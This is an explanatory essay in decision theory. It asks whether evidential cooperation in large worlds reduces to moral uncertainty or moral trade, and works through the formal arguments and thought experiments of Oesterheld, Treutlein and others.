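# Does evidential cooperation in large worlds collapse into moral uncertainty or moral trade?

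## Three reasons to act on values one does not hold

Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) is a proposal in decision theory that an agent should give weight to values it does not share when they are held by distant agents who reason as it does. The reason is that its own cooperation is evidence that they cooperate too. The fullest statement of the idea is Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), which uses the older name multiverse-wide superrationality (MSR).

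Two reasons for accommodating values one does not hold are more familiar than ECL. People may doubt their own moral views, and people whose views differ can strike deals. According to the redundancy objection, ECL adds nothing to these two reasons. The objection is hard to judge quickly because all three reasons often support the same actions, as they do in a case Oesterheld uses to introduce ECL.

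An agent cares only about reducing involuntary suffering, and very little of it remains where she lives. She can remove a bit more, or put the same effort into founding a society of happy people who make art, do science and treat each other well. She places no value on that society, but other agents value it a hundred times as much as she values the extra relief.

She might choose the society for any of three reasons. She might think she could be wrong about what matters. She might expect those who value the society to help her in return. Or she might reason that agents elsewhere who think as she does will probably choose as she does, so her generosity is evidence that they will be generous too.

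### "I may be wrong about what matters"

Moral uncertainty means being unsure which moral view is correct. Philosophers describe it with credences, degrees of belief that sum to 100% across the rival views. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Kira, who must order pork pie, linguine with clams or lentil curry. She has 40% credence that only human welfare counts, 30% that pigs count but clams do not, 10% that all animals count, and 20% that eating pork is absolutely forbidden. She would enjoy the pie most and the curry least.

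If Kira follows the view she finds likeliest, she orders the pie, although she is 60% sure that this is wrong. If she picks the dish most likely to be permissible, she orders the linguine, at 50%. Both rules ignore how much is at stake on each view. The rule with the most support in recent work, maximising expected choiceworthiness, takes the stakes into account. Choiceworthiness is the value that a moral view assigns to an act, and the expected choiceworthiness of an act *a* is

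EC(*a*) = p₁V₁(*a*) + p₂V₂(*a*) + … + pₙVₙ(*a*)

where pᵢ is one's credence in view *i* and Vᵢ(*a*) is the value of the act on that view. Some invented numbers show the effect. Suppose the tastier linguine beats the curry by half a point on the human view and on the view that counts pigs but not clams. The view that counts all animals puts the linguine ten points below the curry, and the pork ban is indifferent between them. The linguine then gains 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and loses 0.1 × 10 = 1. Kira should order the curry, on the strength of a view to which she gives one chance in ten.

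The suffering reducer can reason the same way. If she has some credence in a view on which happiness and art matter, a large gain on that view may outweigh a small loss on the view she favours.

The rule has two well-known problems. A view with tiny credence and enormous stakes can determine every decision, and there is no accepted way to convert a point on one view into points on another, such as how much human pleasure one breach of the pork ban is worth. In *Moral uncertainty*, Bostrom (2009) suggested a different model, the moral parliament. Each view sends delegates in proportion to one's credence in it, the delegates bargain and vote, and one acts on the result. In his example, a person has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism, the view that one should maximise the sum of happiness. The utilitarian delegates give way on most issues to win the one they care about most,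 so the person lives selfishly but donates part of their income to research on existential risks. Newberry and Ord favour a voting rule under which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, which stops a bare majority from deciding every issue.

The bargaining in this parliament resembles trade, but the delegates are imaginary. One person with doubts is all it takes.

### "They will repay me"

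Moral trade needs real partners. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, defines it as "trade that is made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In one of Ord's examples, Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun-rights charity to fight a bill, and her colleague Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a gun-control charity that supports it. These donations would roughly cancel out. Both of them also think well of Oxfam and would rather it received the $2,000, so they agree to send all the money there, without either changing their mind about guns.

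The deal does not depend on exact symmetry. Suppose each believes that their own side's campaigners are twice as effective as the other's. Rebecca then thinks the two donations together do as much good as an unopposed $500 donation to her side. She should still accept the deal if she thinks a dollar to Oxfam does more good than 25 cents to her campaign, and the same goes for Christopher.

The default, meaning what each party would do without an agreement, determines the range of possible deals. Either party can walk away, so a deal has to beat the default on both of their views. Ord points out that moral uncertainty, which otherwise has a similar structure, has no such default. An unsure person weighs her options against each other, and the one she chooses doesn't have to beat a default on each of her views.

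Trust is the practical obstacle. Rebecca has to believe that Christopher will pay Oxfam, and also that he would have funded the gun-control campaign if they had made no deal. Receipts or escrow can help with the payment, but what he would otherwise have done is much harder to establish, sometimes even for Christopher. Where nobody can check or punish, a one-off exchange becomes a prisoner's dilemma, since each side may do better by accepting the other's contribution and withholding its own.

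### "Agents who reason as I do will probably choose as I choose"

ECL begins with a prisoner's dilemma of this kind, in which no one can check on anyone else. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do, but all do better if all cooperate than if all defect. Oesterheld adapts a version by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty players, who cannot communicate and care only about their own money, each send in one letter. Cooperating gives every other player $2, while defecting gives the player herself $5. Each player receives $38 if all cooperate and $5 if all defect.

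If the other nineteen are exact copies of the player, deciding in identical surroundings, the two main theories of rational choice give different answers. Under causal decision theory (CDT), she should choose the act that causes the best expected outcome. Her letter has no effect on what her copies write, and whatever they write, defecting leaves her better off by $5, so she should defect. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she should choose the act that would lead her to expect the best outcome if she performed it. She should expect $38 if she cooperates, since her nineteen copies would cooperate too, but only $5 if she defects. So she should cooperate. Her choice is evidence about theirs, which is enough for EDT even if she cannot affect what they choose.

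No experiment can decide between the two theories. If the player cooperates and wins $38, a defender of CDT will reply that her copies would have cooperated anyway and that she threw away $5. Philosophical opinion does not favor EDT either. In a survey published in 2014 and cited by Oesterheld, about 30% of professional philosophers gave CDT's answer to Newcomb's problem, the standard test case for the two theories, and about 20% gave the opposite answer. ECL does not depend on EDT alone, because several less well-known theories also recommend cooperating with a copy, but it does need some theory that considers more than an action's causal effects.

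Exact copies are not essential. Write d for the correlation between decisions, that is, for how much one player's choice tells her about another's:

d = P(other cooperates | I cooperate) − P(other cooperates | I defect)

For copies, d is 1. In the twenty-player game, cooperating costs her $5 and raises the number of other cooperators she should expect by 19d, which is worth 38d dollars to her. She should therefore cooperate under EDT whenever d is greater than 5/38, or about 0.13.

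So far all the players want money. ECL must also extend the argument to similar reasoners with different goals. *Commenting on MSR, Part 1*, published by the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a research group that works on reducing suffering, argues that a decision depends mostly on the structure of the payoffs, not their content. If one agent is offered apples for pressing a button and another is offered money, and they want their rewards equally badly, they face the same problem. An agent who wants less suffering and an agent who wants more art could then reason about cooperation in the same way and reach the same answer.

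The argument depends heavily on this step, which is open to doubt. In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) sketches a model of decision-making on which agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with others. On that model, the suffering reducer's choice is mainly evidence about what other suffering reducers choose, so she has far less to gain by serving anyone else's values.

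The world has to be large partly because close similarity in reasoning is rare. When Hofstadter put a game like this to twenty friends and colleagues, fourteen defected and six cooperated. One of the cooperators had flipped a coin, and another did not want to go on record as a defector. Neighbours also know too much about each other, which is not a problem with agents too far away to observe. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker with an excellent record of prediction who tells a player, just before she posts her letter, that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect. She now learns almost nothing new from her own choice, so d falls to about zero and she no longer has an evidential reason to cooperate.

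With a million other players instead of nineteen, the same calculation favours cooperation as soon as d exceeds 0.0000025. This overstates the case for ECL, because a cooperator in this game pays $2 to every other player however many there are. Real cooperators have limited resources, and each new value system in the compromise takes a share of them. For this reason, CLR's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* attributes the gains to comparative advantage and shared priorities rather than to the number of cooperators. A very large universe does make it almost certain that suitable partners exist, meaning agents who reason much as we do, want other things and are out of contact with us. Oesterheld uses "multiverse" for any physical theory that implies enough such agents, including one on which ordinary space is infinite.

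The suffering reducer's partner might be an agent who cares about art and lives in a world already full of it, where much suffering remains and would be easy to relieve. If the two reason alike, the suffering reducer's decision to found the happy society is evidence that the art lover relieves the suffering. With many such agents, cooperation is no longer a matter of pairwise exchange, and on Oesterheld's account every cooperator should maximise the same weighted sum of all their utility functions, called the compromise utility function.

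### What "collapse" could mean

The redundancy objection has two forms, one for each of the older reasons.

According to the moral-trade form of the collapse claim, ECL is moral trade with distant partners. Each side serves the other's values and does better by its own, and the only difference from ordinary moral trade is that the two sides never make an explicit agreement. People new to ECL often ask whether it is anything more than this. The question is natural given the vocabulary, since Oesterheld writes of "gains from trade" and CLR's *Overview* of work on ECL includes a talk called "Moral Trade".

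The moral-uncertainty form of the collapse claim has no known author, so it has to be reconstructed. Someone unsure of her values spreads her credence over many moral views and maximises a weighted sum. Someone who practises ECL does the same with weights over the values of agents who reason as she does. If many careful reasoners hold a view, that is some evidence for it, so the two sets of weights should be similar. ECL would then be a roundabout way of being modest about one's own opinions. The closest published claim is CLR's suggestion that people who are undecided about ethics follow MSR instead of spending time on moral deliberation. This offers ECL as a substitute for settling one's values but does not claim that the two are the same.

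Either form of the collapse claim could mean any of three things. The first is that ECL uses the same formula as its rival. This has some merit, because expected choiceworthiness and the compromise utility function are both weighted sums. But a shared formula proves little, since a student's average grade and a bridge's centre of mass are weighted sums too. The comparison should instead rest on where the weights come from.

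Collapse could also mean that ECL gives the same advice, and much of the time it does. CLR's *Reasons to Be Nice to Other Value Systems* (2014) collects arguments for helping other value systems when doing so takes little sacrifice, and lists moral uncertainty and superrationality as separate arguments. CLR also says that a simple ECL rule of thumb (help other cooperators a lot when it takes little sacrifice, and avoid harming them for small gains) would suit people who reject ECL. But agreement in these easy cases doesn't establish agreement in all cases, and in the same post CLR expresses the hope that ECL supports giving other values more weight than this rule does.

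The third possibility is that ECL gives the same justification as moral uncertainty or moral trade. Two people can do the same thing for unrelated reasons, as in Oesterheld's example of an egoist in sixteenth-century Spain who behaves like a devout Catholic because the authorities punish anyone who does not. Her conduct matches a believer's until the punishments stop. Justifications matter in practice because they determine when a piece of advice stops applying. A person who becomes convinced of CDT loses the evidential reason for cooperating with distant agents, but keeps any doubts about her own values and any deals she had made with her neighbours.

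In its strongest form, the redundancy objection is that ECL supplies neither new advice nor a new justification. One clear case in which ECL recommends an act and moral uncertainty does not would refute the claim that ECL's advice reduces to that of moral uncertainty. But moral trade might still recommend that act. To show that ECL gives new advice, its defenders need a case in which ECL recommends an act that neither moral uncertainty nor moral trade recommends.

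## Testing ECL against moral uncertainty: an agent sure of its values

The case for folding ECL into moral uncertainty is at its best in the mathematics, since both rely on a weighted sum. Oesterheld writes the compromise utility function as

u* = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λₙuₙ

where uᵢ is the utility function of cooperator *i*, a numerical scale of how much she values each outcome, and λᵢ is the weight on it. The sum comes from a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. Its main premise is weak. If every cooperator likes one gamble at least as much as another, the compromise should rank it at least as high. Any compromise that meets this condition, and also obeys the standard axioms of expected utility, has to be a weighted sum. A person torn between moral views could accept the same premise about her views, and the theorem would then lead her to the same formula.

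ECL and theories of moral uncertainty also both need a way to put utility functions on a common scale. Multiplying every value in a function by 100 leaves the preferences it describes unchanged, but makes it count a hundred times as much in the sum. One option is to set everyone's best outcome at 1 and worst at 0. Oesterheld rejects this because some agents would lose by joining the compromise. Suppose one agent cares almost entirely about a state of the world that is rarely attainable, while another sorts outcomes into good and bad, and most decisions affect which she gets. The compromise would serve the second agent nearly all the time. Oesterheld prefers variance normalisation, which rescales the functions so that they all have the same variance. A value system that is usually hard to benefit then counts for more on the rare occasions when someone can benefit it. He says he learned of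 the method from the literature on moral uncertainty.

A critic could fairly ask what is left of ECL once it has taken both its formula and its units from its rival.

### What the weights stand for

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't fix the weights given to different value systems, and even allows an agent to put all the weight on her own values. Under moral uncertainty, the weights are the agent's credences in different moral theories. Oesterheld sets them so that every correlated cooperator expects the same gain from the compromise, or perhaps a gain proportional to the resources she brings.

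Under the proviso about resources, a billionaire's values get orders of magnitude more weight than a beggar's. Oesterheld concedes that most people would find this unethical, but the weighting makes sense as a term of cooperation, since a rich agent would have no reason to join if she had to give up half her fortune for very little in return. The weights would be absurd as credences, because inheriting money doesn't make a person's moral view more likely to be true.

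Credence in a moral view and that view's weight in an ECL compromise depend on different evidence. Suppose the suffering reducer finds a very strong argument that art has no value in itself. Her credence in the art lover's view should fall, perhaps to zero. But the view's weight in the compromise should stay the same as long as art lovers elsewhere still hold it and keep reasoning about cooperation as she does. Now suppose she learns instead that every art lover in the universe follows CDT. Oesterheld's compromise leaves out agents who do not cooperate on evidential grounds, so the art lovers' weight drops to zero, even though the case for art has not changed. The same rule leaves out young children and animals. Oesterheld cares about their welfare anyway, and takes this as a sign that ECL is not the whole of morality.

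Some evidence affects both moral uncertainty and the case for cooperation under ECL. If thoughtful strangers across the universe value art, an agent focused on reducing suffering has slightly more reason to think they are right, and also more potential partners. But if a thousand strangers all took that view from one teacher, the agent would gain a thousand potential partners and only about as much evidence for the view as one independent opinion provides.

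ECL involves its own uncertainty about values, because nobody knows what distant agents want. Oesterheld compares ECL with Evan Williams's dissertation on how to act when the correct moral theory is unknown, and finds many of their conclusions similar. But what distant agents value is an empirical question, and Oesterheld looks for clues in evolutionary psychology and the study of cultures. He does not believe that moral theories can be objectively true or false, so he can hardly be offering ECL as a hedge against uncertainty about which one is true.

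The moral parliament does without a weighted sum, and so does a more formal model. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, treat moral views as the players in a bargaining game. The agent picks the option that maximises

(u₁ − z₁)^p₁ × (u₂ − z₂)^p₂ × …

where pᵢ is her credence in view *i* and zᵢ is what that view gets if the bargaining breaks down. Credences now act as bargaining power. But Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no obvious fact about what would happen if the views failed to agree, so they have to choose a stand-in, such as a lottery in which each view gets its way with a probability equal to the agent's credence in it. ECL needs a baseline too, since the weights depend on how much each cooperator gains, and Oesterheld is unsure which baseline is right. One of his candidates is the outcome an agent should expect if she defects.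 That depends on what other agents are like, however hard it is to estimate.

In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) describe a case that shows what happens to such bargains when the agent is no longer uncertain. Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours funding a fertility programme, and anti-natalism, which opposes bringing people into existence and favours funding contraception. If she split her money between the two programmes, the donations would cancel out. Malaria nets do some good on both views, so imaginary representatives of the two views should agree to fund nets, in an internal version of Ord's moral trade.

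If Jane becomes sure of anti-natalism, moral uncertainty no longer gives her a reason to compromise, and she should fund contraception. Under ECL, she should still buy the nets if her restraint is good enough evidence that utilitarians in the mirror-image position elsewhere will also buy nets instead of paying for more births.

### Helping without any doubt

The suffering reducer's choice allows a calculation. She can produce 1 unit of value by her own lights or 100 units by the art lover's. (The numbers assume that units on the two views are comparable, which is a large assumption.)

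If she considers only moral uncertainty and has credence p in the art lover's view, founding the happy society is worth 100p to her and the extra relief is worth 1 − p. She should found the society if p is greater than 1/101, or just under 1%. If she is sure of her own view, p is zero and she should choose the relief, even if the art lover valued the society at a million units.

ECL can be tested alone if p is zero and an art lover elsewhere faces the mirror-image choice. On Oesterheld's account, the suffering reducer should help if the benefit to the art lover exceeds her own sacrifice divided by d, the correlation between their decisions. For example, if each agent is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, d is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and the benefit must exceed 5/3 of the sacrifice. In the suffering reducer's case the condition is 100d > 1, so any d above 0.01 is enough. If d is 0.02 and she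 has no moral doubt, she should found the society under ECL but not under moral uncertainty.

The example still works if the suffering reducer is less sure of its values, as a critic may say it should be. Suppose the society is worth only 3 units to the art lover, and the suffering reducer gives the art lover's view a credence of 10%. Moral uncertainty on its own still favours the relief, by 0.9 to 0.3, but a correlation of 0.5 would reverse the verdict. Whether correlations between agents with different values ever get that high is disputed, but low correlations would limit how often ECL applies without turning it into a form of moral doubt.

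The two reasons can also add up. As a constructed illustration, go back to the original stakes and let the suffering reducer have both some credence p in the art lover's view and some correlation d with an art lover who faces the mirror-image choice. The net value of helping is then

100p + (1 − p)(100d − 1) − pd

The first term is the value of the society if the art lover's view is correct. The middle term covers the case in which her own view is correct. Her helping is then evidence that the art lover will relieve suffering elsewhere, but she gives up 1 unit of relief by helping. The last term is a small correction for the unit of art that an art lover gives up by helping her, which is a loss if art is what matters.

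| Credence p | Correlation d | Net value of helping |
|---|---|---|
| 0.006 | 0 | −0.39 |
| 0 | 0.006 | −0.40 |
| 0.006 | 0.006 | +0.20 |

Neither reason is strong enough alone, but together they are. At these stakes she should help, roughly, whenever p and d add up to more than 0.01. If ECL were just moral uncertainty, this sum would count one consideration twice and the +0.20 would be a mistake. But the sum doesn't seem to double count, because 100p is the value of what she does herself and 100d is the value of what the art lover does.

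In a nastier example from Oesterheld, twenty pure sadists, who want only to torture, play the letter game for hours with a victim instead of dollars. If the numbers carry over, universal cooperation gives each of them 38 hours, or 760 in total, and universal defection gives each of them 5, or 100 in total. With enough correlation, each sadist has reason to cooperate based on his own goals, without any moral doubt. A sadist who suspected that torture was wrong would have a reason to defect, since cooperating adds 38 hours of torture to the world and defecting adds only 5. The correlation would strengthen that reason, because his cooperation would be evidence of still more torture by the others.

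The example also distinguishes ECL from altruism. Gary Drescher has argued that cooperation of this kind can serve as a foundation for morality, but Oesterheld disagrees. He distinguishes caring about other people's welfare from benefiting them because it serves some other goal, and says ECL only gives reasons for benefiting them. An agent uses ECL to work out what its existing values recommend.

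ECL can give a confident agent a reason to spread doubts she does not share. Oesterheld describes himself as primarily a utilitarian, yet he thinks ECL gives us reason to promote moral pluralism, because people with a single narrow view miss gains from compromise. He counts moral uncertainty as one version of pluralism. He also favours promoting moral reflection, because many agents elsewhere probably want their more considered values to prevail. An unsure person has reason to reflect simply because she may be wrong, whereas a sure agent would encourage reflection for the sake of others. Oesterheld isn't certain how much they would welcome it, since people often endorse reflection in the expectation that it will prove them right, and they can't all be right.

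### Weights chosen in ignorance

The gap narrows if agents settle the weights before they know their own position, because an agent who doesn't know which values she will hold looks much like one who doesn't know which values are right. Harsanyi defended equal weights by asking what a person would choose if she did not yet know who she was going to be. Oesterheld sees extra appeal in this argument given updatelessness, the policy of acting as one would have committed to act before learning one's position.

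In Oesterheld's example, one agent likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and another has the opposite taste. Tomorrow both will have access to a distant machine that makes only one flavour, but they don't know which. Each can press a button that sends cake to himself or a button that sends 20% more to the other agent. They can't communicate, and their decisions correlate perfectly.

Suppose the selfish button gives the agent who presses it 1 cake, the generous button gives the other agent 1.2, and the flavours are equally likely. If both agents always press the selfish button, each gets one cake worth either 1 or 2 to him, so he expects 1.5. If they agree today to maximise the unweighted sum of their utilities, all 2.2 cakes will go to whoever likes the flavour better. Each then has an even chance of 4.4 or nothing, which is worth 2.2 on average. But once the machine turns out to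 make vanilla, the strawberry lover has to press the generous button and gets no cake. If he could renegotiate, he would want new weights that have both agents press the generous button, so that each gets 1.2 cakes. Beforehand, a policy of renegotiating would be worth only 1.8 to each of them.

A strawberry lover who sticks to the original weights has no doubts about what he likes, even though he looks like someone acting on an impartial morality. His ignorance was about the machine, and he gives up the cake because the policy was worth more to him when he adopted it. If we imagine an earlier point at which he did not know his own tastes either, the weights become probabilities of being one agent or another. A sadist then gets the same weight as a saint, though no sensible set of moral credences would weight their views equally.

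CLR doubts that ECL can use this kind of ignorance. Even someone who has barely thought about it will have a hunch about whether her values would do well under such weights. If she commits because the hunch is favourable, her commitment is little evidence of what agents with unfavourable hunches will do. So the version of ECL that looks most like moral uncertainty may also rely on the weakest correlations. Oesterheld is less worried, because he thinks we know too little about the multiverse for the weights to shift much.

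### If everyone ends up with the same values

A moral realist, who believes that there are moral facts, could argue that agents' values differ only temporarily. Perhaps any rational agent who investigates morality for long enough arrives at the same truths. Agents who reason alike would then end up with the same values, and ECL would do little more than coordinate agents who already agree. The considered views of distant reasoners would also be good evidence of what the suffering reducer would come to believe, so her credences should follow theirs. The redundancy objection is strongest under these conditions.

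Oesterheld replies that decision theory is about achieving goals and gives an agent no reason to revise them, as the sadists show. He adds that the writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian Tomasik agree on the importance of non-causal reasoning but have very different values. Two people are weak evidence, and a realist can say that neither has finished thinking. CLR reports the same pattern more widely among effective altruists, people who try to work out how to do the most good. Some of them share values but disagree strongly about decision theory, while others agree about decision theory but have very different values. Eventual agreement would not be enough for the realist anyway, because agents who have to act before they converge have different values when they act, and ECL can still apply to them.

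CLR's suggestion that undecided people follow ECL instead of deliberating also makes ECL resemble moral uncertainty. How good this advice is depends on d. If the correlation is perfect, an agent in Oesterheld's symmetrical model gives her own values no priority over those of other cooperators, so it matters little which values are hers. If d is 0.01, she should sacrifice a unit of her own values only for more than 100 units of someone else's, so she badly needs to know what her own values are.

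### Sure of her values, unsure of her decision theory

An agent can know exactly what she values and still be unsure whether to follow EDT or CDT. This doubt is easy to confuse with moral uncertainty. In *The Evidentialist's Wager*, MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues argue that if she is an altruist and ought to hedge between the theories, she should usually do what EDT recommends, even if she thinks CDT is much more likely to be correct.

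Their main example is a version of Newcomb's problem. Box A holds one dose of a cure for a fatal disease. Box B holds ten doses if a predictor with 99% accuracy predicted that the agent would take only B, and is empty otherwise. Under EDT, taking only B is better by 8.8 expected lives. Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by one life. An agent who has 99% credence in CDT and weighs the stakes by her credences should therefore take both.

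But in a large universe other agents face similar choices, and under EDT her decision is also evidence about theirs. Under CDT these agents make no difference. If taking one box makes each of them 1% more likely to do the same, 1,025 of them are enough for hedging between the two theories to favor one box. MacAskill and colleagues leave open whether people ought to hedge in this way, partly because people can also be unsure how to hedge, and then unsure how to handle that further uncertainty.

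The suffering reducer's values stay fixed throughout this argument, but she may doubt which decision theory is right. Let q be her credence in EDT, with the rest in CDT, under which helping only loses her 1 unit. If she has no moral doubt, helping is worth 100qd − 1. Doubt about decision theory therefore scales down the correlation d, whereas doubt about values adds a separate term. If d is 0.02, she should help only if she thinks EDT more likely than not.

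With the cure, a large number of agents makes up for a low q, because every agent who takes one box saves lives that she wants saved. The same may not hold in ECL, where more partners also mean more values to serve, so CLR sees no strong wager in favour of ECL. A comment by Oesterheld, printed with CLR's post, suggests an indirect wager. Suppose that on one account of correlation, only ten agents are correlated with her, and all of them share her values. On a rival account, a million agents who share her values are correlated with her, along with 200,000 who don't share them. She has far more at stake if the rival account is true, so she has reason to act as if it were, and she would then have 200,000 partners whose values differ from hers.

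## Testing ECL against moral trade: partners who cannot repay

If an agent's morality is whatever she values, ECL comes close to Ord's definition of moral trade, although some of the goods are unusual. An agent can act only in her own region of the universe, so she can't satisfy a distant partner's wish to eat ice cream. The goods may also have little to do with morality. If correlated agents elsewhere would like our region to contain many green triangles because they find that funny, ECL gives us a reason to make green triangles, and this is hard to call a moral trade. The need for correlation may also rule out some deals that parties in contact could make. But someone who raises the redundancy objection can accept all of this and say that ECL is still moral trade, with strange goods and fewer possible deals.

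The most developed formal model of ECL seems to support this view. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, treats ECL as a bargaining problem with incomplete information. The players live in different universes, and each has a type, which consists of her values and her circumstances. She knows her own type but has only probabilities for everyone else's. With two types and a very large number of players, a compromise benefits her type if

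(share of other type) × (gain from each) > (share of own type) × (loss from each)

where the shares are her own estimates. As an invented example, suppose each suffering reducer who joins gives up 1 unit of relief, and each art lover who joins provides 4. If a quarter of the players are art lovers, the suffering reducers gain 0.25 × 4 = 1 unit per player and lose 0.75. If only a tenth are art lovers, they gain 0.4 and lose 0.9, so they should stay out. Treutlein counts doubts about whether others are similar enough to cooperate as part of the estimated shares. If DiGiovanni is right that agents correlate mainly with those who share their values, the left-hand side shrinks and fewer compromises are worth joining.

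The gains from trade can also shrink faster than a player's estimate of the other type's share. In one of Treutlein's examples, where the benefit from resources grows with their square root, halving that estimate cuts the gains to roughly a quarter.

Treutlein's version of ECL is closer to trade than Oesterheld's. Treutlein objects to variance normalisation because it can leave an agent worse off than it would be without a compromise, which no trader would accept. He is more favourable to the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the parties' gains over the default.

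But the players never bargain, since they can't talk to each other or enforce anything. For Treutlein, the Nash solution is a possible focal point, an outcome each player might choose because she expects the others to choose it too. She still needs a reason to do her part. In a Nash equilibrium, each player does as well as she can given what the others do, and in Treutlein's main model this means that everyone serves only their own values. He therefore uses dependency equilibria, a concept from the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, in which players judge their acts as EDT does. Treutlein proves that any outcome that improves on a Nash equilibrium for some players and makes none worse off is a dependency equilibrium. He also proves that if the players' acts are independent, a dependency equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so without the correlation nobody has a reason to keep to the compromise.

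### The donation ladder

An ordinary trade usually needs an agreement, a way to check or enforce it, and a partner who can repay. ECL needs no agreement, but without one it is harder to know what the other side wants. Christopher can tell Rebecca that he thinks well of Oxfam, while the suffering reducer has to work out from first principles what distant agents value. *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* accepts ECL in theory but argues that it changes what people should do only if they have correlated counterparts with different values and can find out what those values are, how common each is and which actions would serve them. It argues that the existing arguments for these conditions rest on very questionable premises.

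Oesterheld describes a donation ladder to show that ECL doesn't require repayment either. Each person on a long list can either cooperate, by giving $5 to the next person, or defect, by keeping $2 for herself. The players reason alike, care only about their own money, and don't know their positions. Nobody can give to the first player, and the last player has nobody to give to.

Reciprocity gives a player no reason to cooperate here. The person she helps can never help her, and the person who might help her will never gain or lose by what she does. Repeating the game wouldn't change this, because the effects of her help only move further along the ladder, away from her. If the players instead formed a circle and played many times, her help could eventually lead to someone helping her, although a single defector could break the chain.

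Correlation does give her a reason to cooperate. If she cooperates, she should expect 5 × P(predecessor cooperates | I cooperate) dollars. If she defects, she should expect 2 + 5 × P(predecessor cooperates | I defect). Cooperating is better when 5d > 2, where d is the difference between the two probabilities, so d must be above 0.4. This ignores the ends of the list. In a list of 100 people, a player has a 1% chance of being first and having no predecessor, which raises the threshold only to about 0.404.

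In the ladder, ECL can require cooperation without a contract, though a critic might say the players are in effect following one. If the 100 players could meet before learning their positions, they would all sign an agreement to pass on the $5, since it would be worth $4.95 to each of them on average, compared with $2 if everyone defected. That contract would require the same act as ECL. But the players have not met, and without a contract a trader should keep the $2, while a player who follows EDT should still pass on the $5 if the correlation is strong enough.

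Cooperation on the ladder is less reliable if the players know their positions. The first player has no predecessor, so she defects. The second expects this, and so defects too. The same reasoning leads every later player to defect. Oesterheld suggests that players far from the top may do better if they can avoid following this chain and reason only that their predecessor is in nearly the same situation and will probably choose as they do.

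Updatelessness prevents the unravelling. If all the players are updateless, the first one cooperates, and so does everyone after her. She gives up $2 and gets nothing back, much as she would if the players had signed a contract to cooperate. This makes updateless ECL look more like trade than ordinary ECL does. But nobody can enforce the policy, and if she is not already updateless, she does better by defecting once she knows she is first.

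### Whom to help and whom to leave out

Oesterheld gives a case similar to the ladder, in which a civilisation meets a far more primitive one. Its leader's advisers want to destroy the weaker civilisation and take its resources. That civilisation can't return the favour if she spares it, so she has little reason based on trade to refuse. But most civilisations conceal themselves, so she doesn't know whether stronger ones exist that might one day find hers. If their leaders reason as she does, her sparing the weaker civilisation is evidence that they would spare hers.

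In another of Oesterheld's examples, Luca believes that computation alone can't produce consciousness, so he doesn't care what happens in entirely computable universes. The inhabitants of those universes can still reason about decision theory and may care about what happens in his, but nothing they do in their own universes matters to him. Oesterheld thinks Luca should nevertheless serve their values when he gives up little by doing so, because this makes it more likely that other agents, including some he can't help, will serve his.

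An agent who excludes everyone who can't return her help therefore has reason to expect that agents whose help she can't return will exclude her. Oesterheld thinks the only safe exclusion is his own, of agents who don't cooperate on evidential grounds, because every evidential cooperator knows that it will never apply to her. Moral trade excludes different agents. A neighbour who follows CDT and returns favours is a good trading partner, but ECL excludes her. ECL includes the inhabitants of Luca's computable universes, who have nothing to trade.

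The direction of the evidence can also matter, since agents may know different things about one another. Suppose Alice's choice is evidence about Bob's, Bob's is evidence about Charlie's, and Charlie's is evidence about Alice's, with no other links. Bob is the one Alice can hope to influence, and she wants him to help her, so she needs a rule that would lead him to do that, even if it doesn't have her help him. If everyone helps the person whose choice is evidence about their own, Alice helps Charlie, Charlie helps Bob, and Bob helps Alice. All three receive help, though none of them repays the person who gave it.

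How strongly others correlate with an agent should also matter, although Oesterheld isn't sure that the result for two agents extends to more complicated networks. If it does, cooperators might form clusters of agents who reason similarly. If the agents who reason most similarly also share the same values, they would have little left to trade.

### Cheating and checking

In ordinary cooperation, an agent benefits from how others respond to what they see her do. A favour nobody notices earns her nothing, and convincing others that she has cooperated is as good as cooperating and may require less of her. Oesterheld points out that under ECL, an unnoticed favour is worth as much to her as one that others notice. If she talks at length about cooperation while quietly serving her own values, she should expect correlated agents to do the same, and she loses the benefit of their help. Likewise,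 if she wastes her time worrying that others might cheat her, she should expect them to waste theirs too.

An agent can still deceive herself by thinking she follows one rule of cooperation while actually following another, which CLR calls "superrationalizing". Suppose her values are popular, and she decides that everyone should keep things simple and support whatever benefits the most value systems. She may think this rule is neutral, but she finds it attractive because it favours her. Agents with rare values don't share that motive, so her choice is weak evidence about theirs. If they are biased in the same way, they will adopt rules that favour rare values, and she won't get the gains she counted on.

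ECL also differs from moral trade in how information affects cooperation. Rebecca's trade with Christopher becomes safer the more she can find out about him. Under ECL, learning what the other party has chosen can remove the reason to cooperate, as the postal worker's report did in the letter game. An updateless agent might still cooperate if it and the other party reason similarly enough.

CLR warns against treating other humans who take ECL seriously as one's "actual" partners in the compromise. It is debatable whether any two people on Earth are correlated closely enough for ECL to apply, and checking whether the other person keeps her side of the compromise may break whatever correlation there is. But CLR still recommends cooperating with such people, because we understand and can serve their values better than those of aliens.

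Suppose the suffering reducer makes a deal with an art-loving neighbour and could cheat without being caught. If only the deal matters, she should cheat. Under ECL, cheating would be evidence that agents elsewhere who reason as she does also cheat, including some who would otherwise have relieved suffering. She might gain a little from cheating her neighbour but lose far more elsewhere. The neighbour benefits if she keeps the deal, but her reason for keeping it is the evidence it gives about how those distant agents act. This reason applies only if she accepts ECL. CLR notes that someone sure that ECL is false could pretend to believe in it to win other people's cooperation, though CLR thinks this would be a terrible idea.

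### Trade by prediction

Acausal trade lies between ordinary trade and ECL. The parties have no contact, as in ECL, but each acts because it predicts that the other will act in return.

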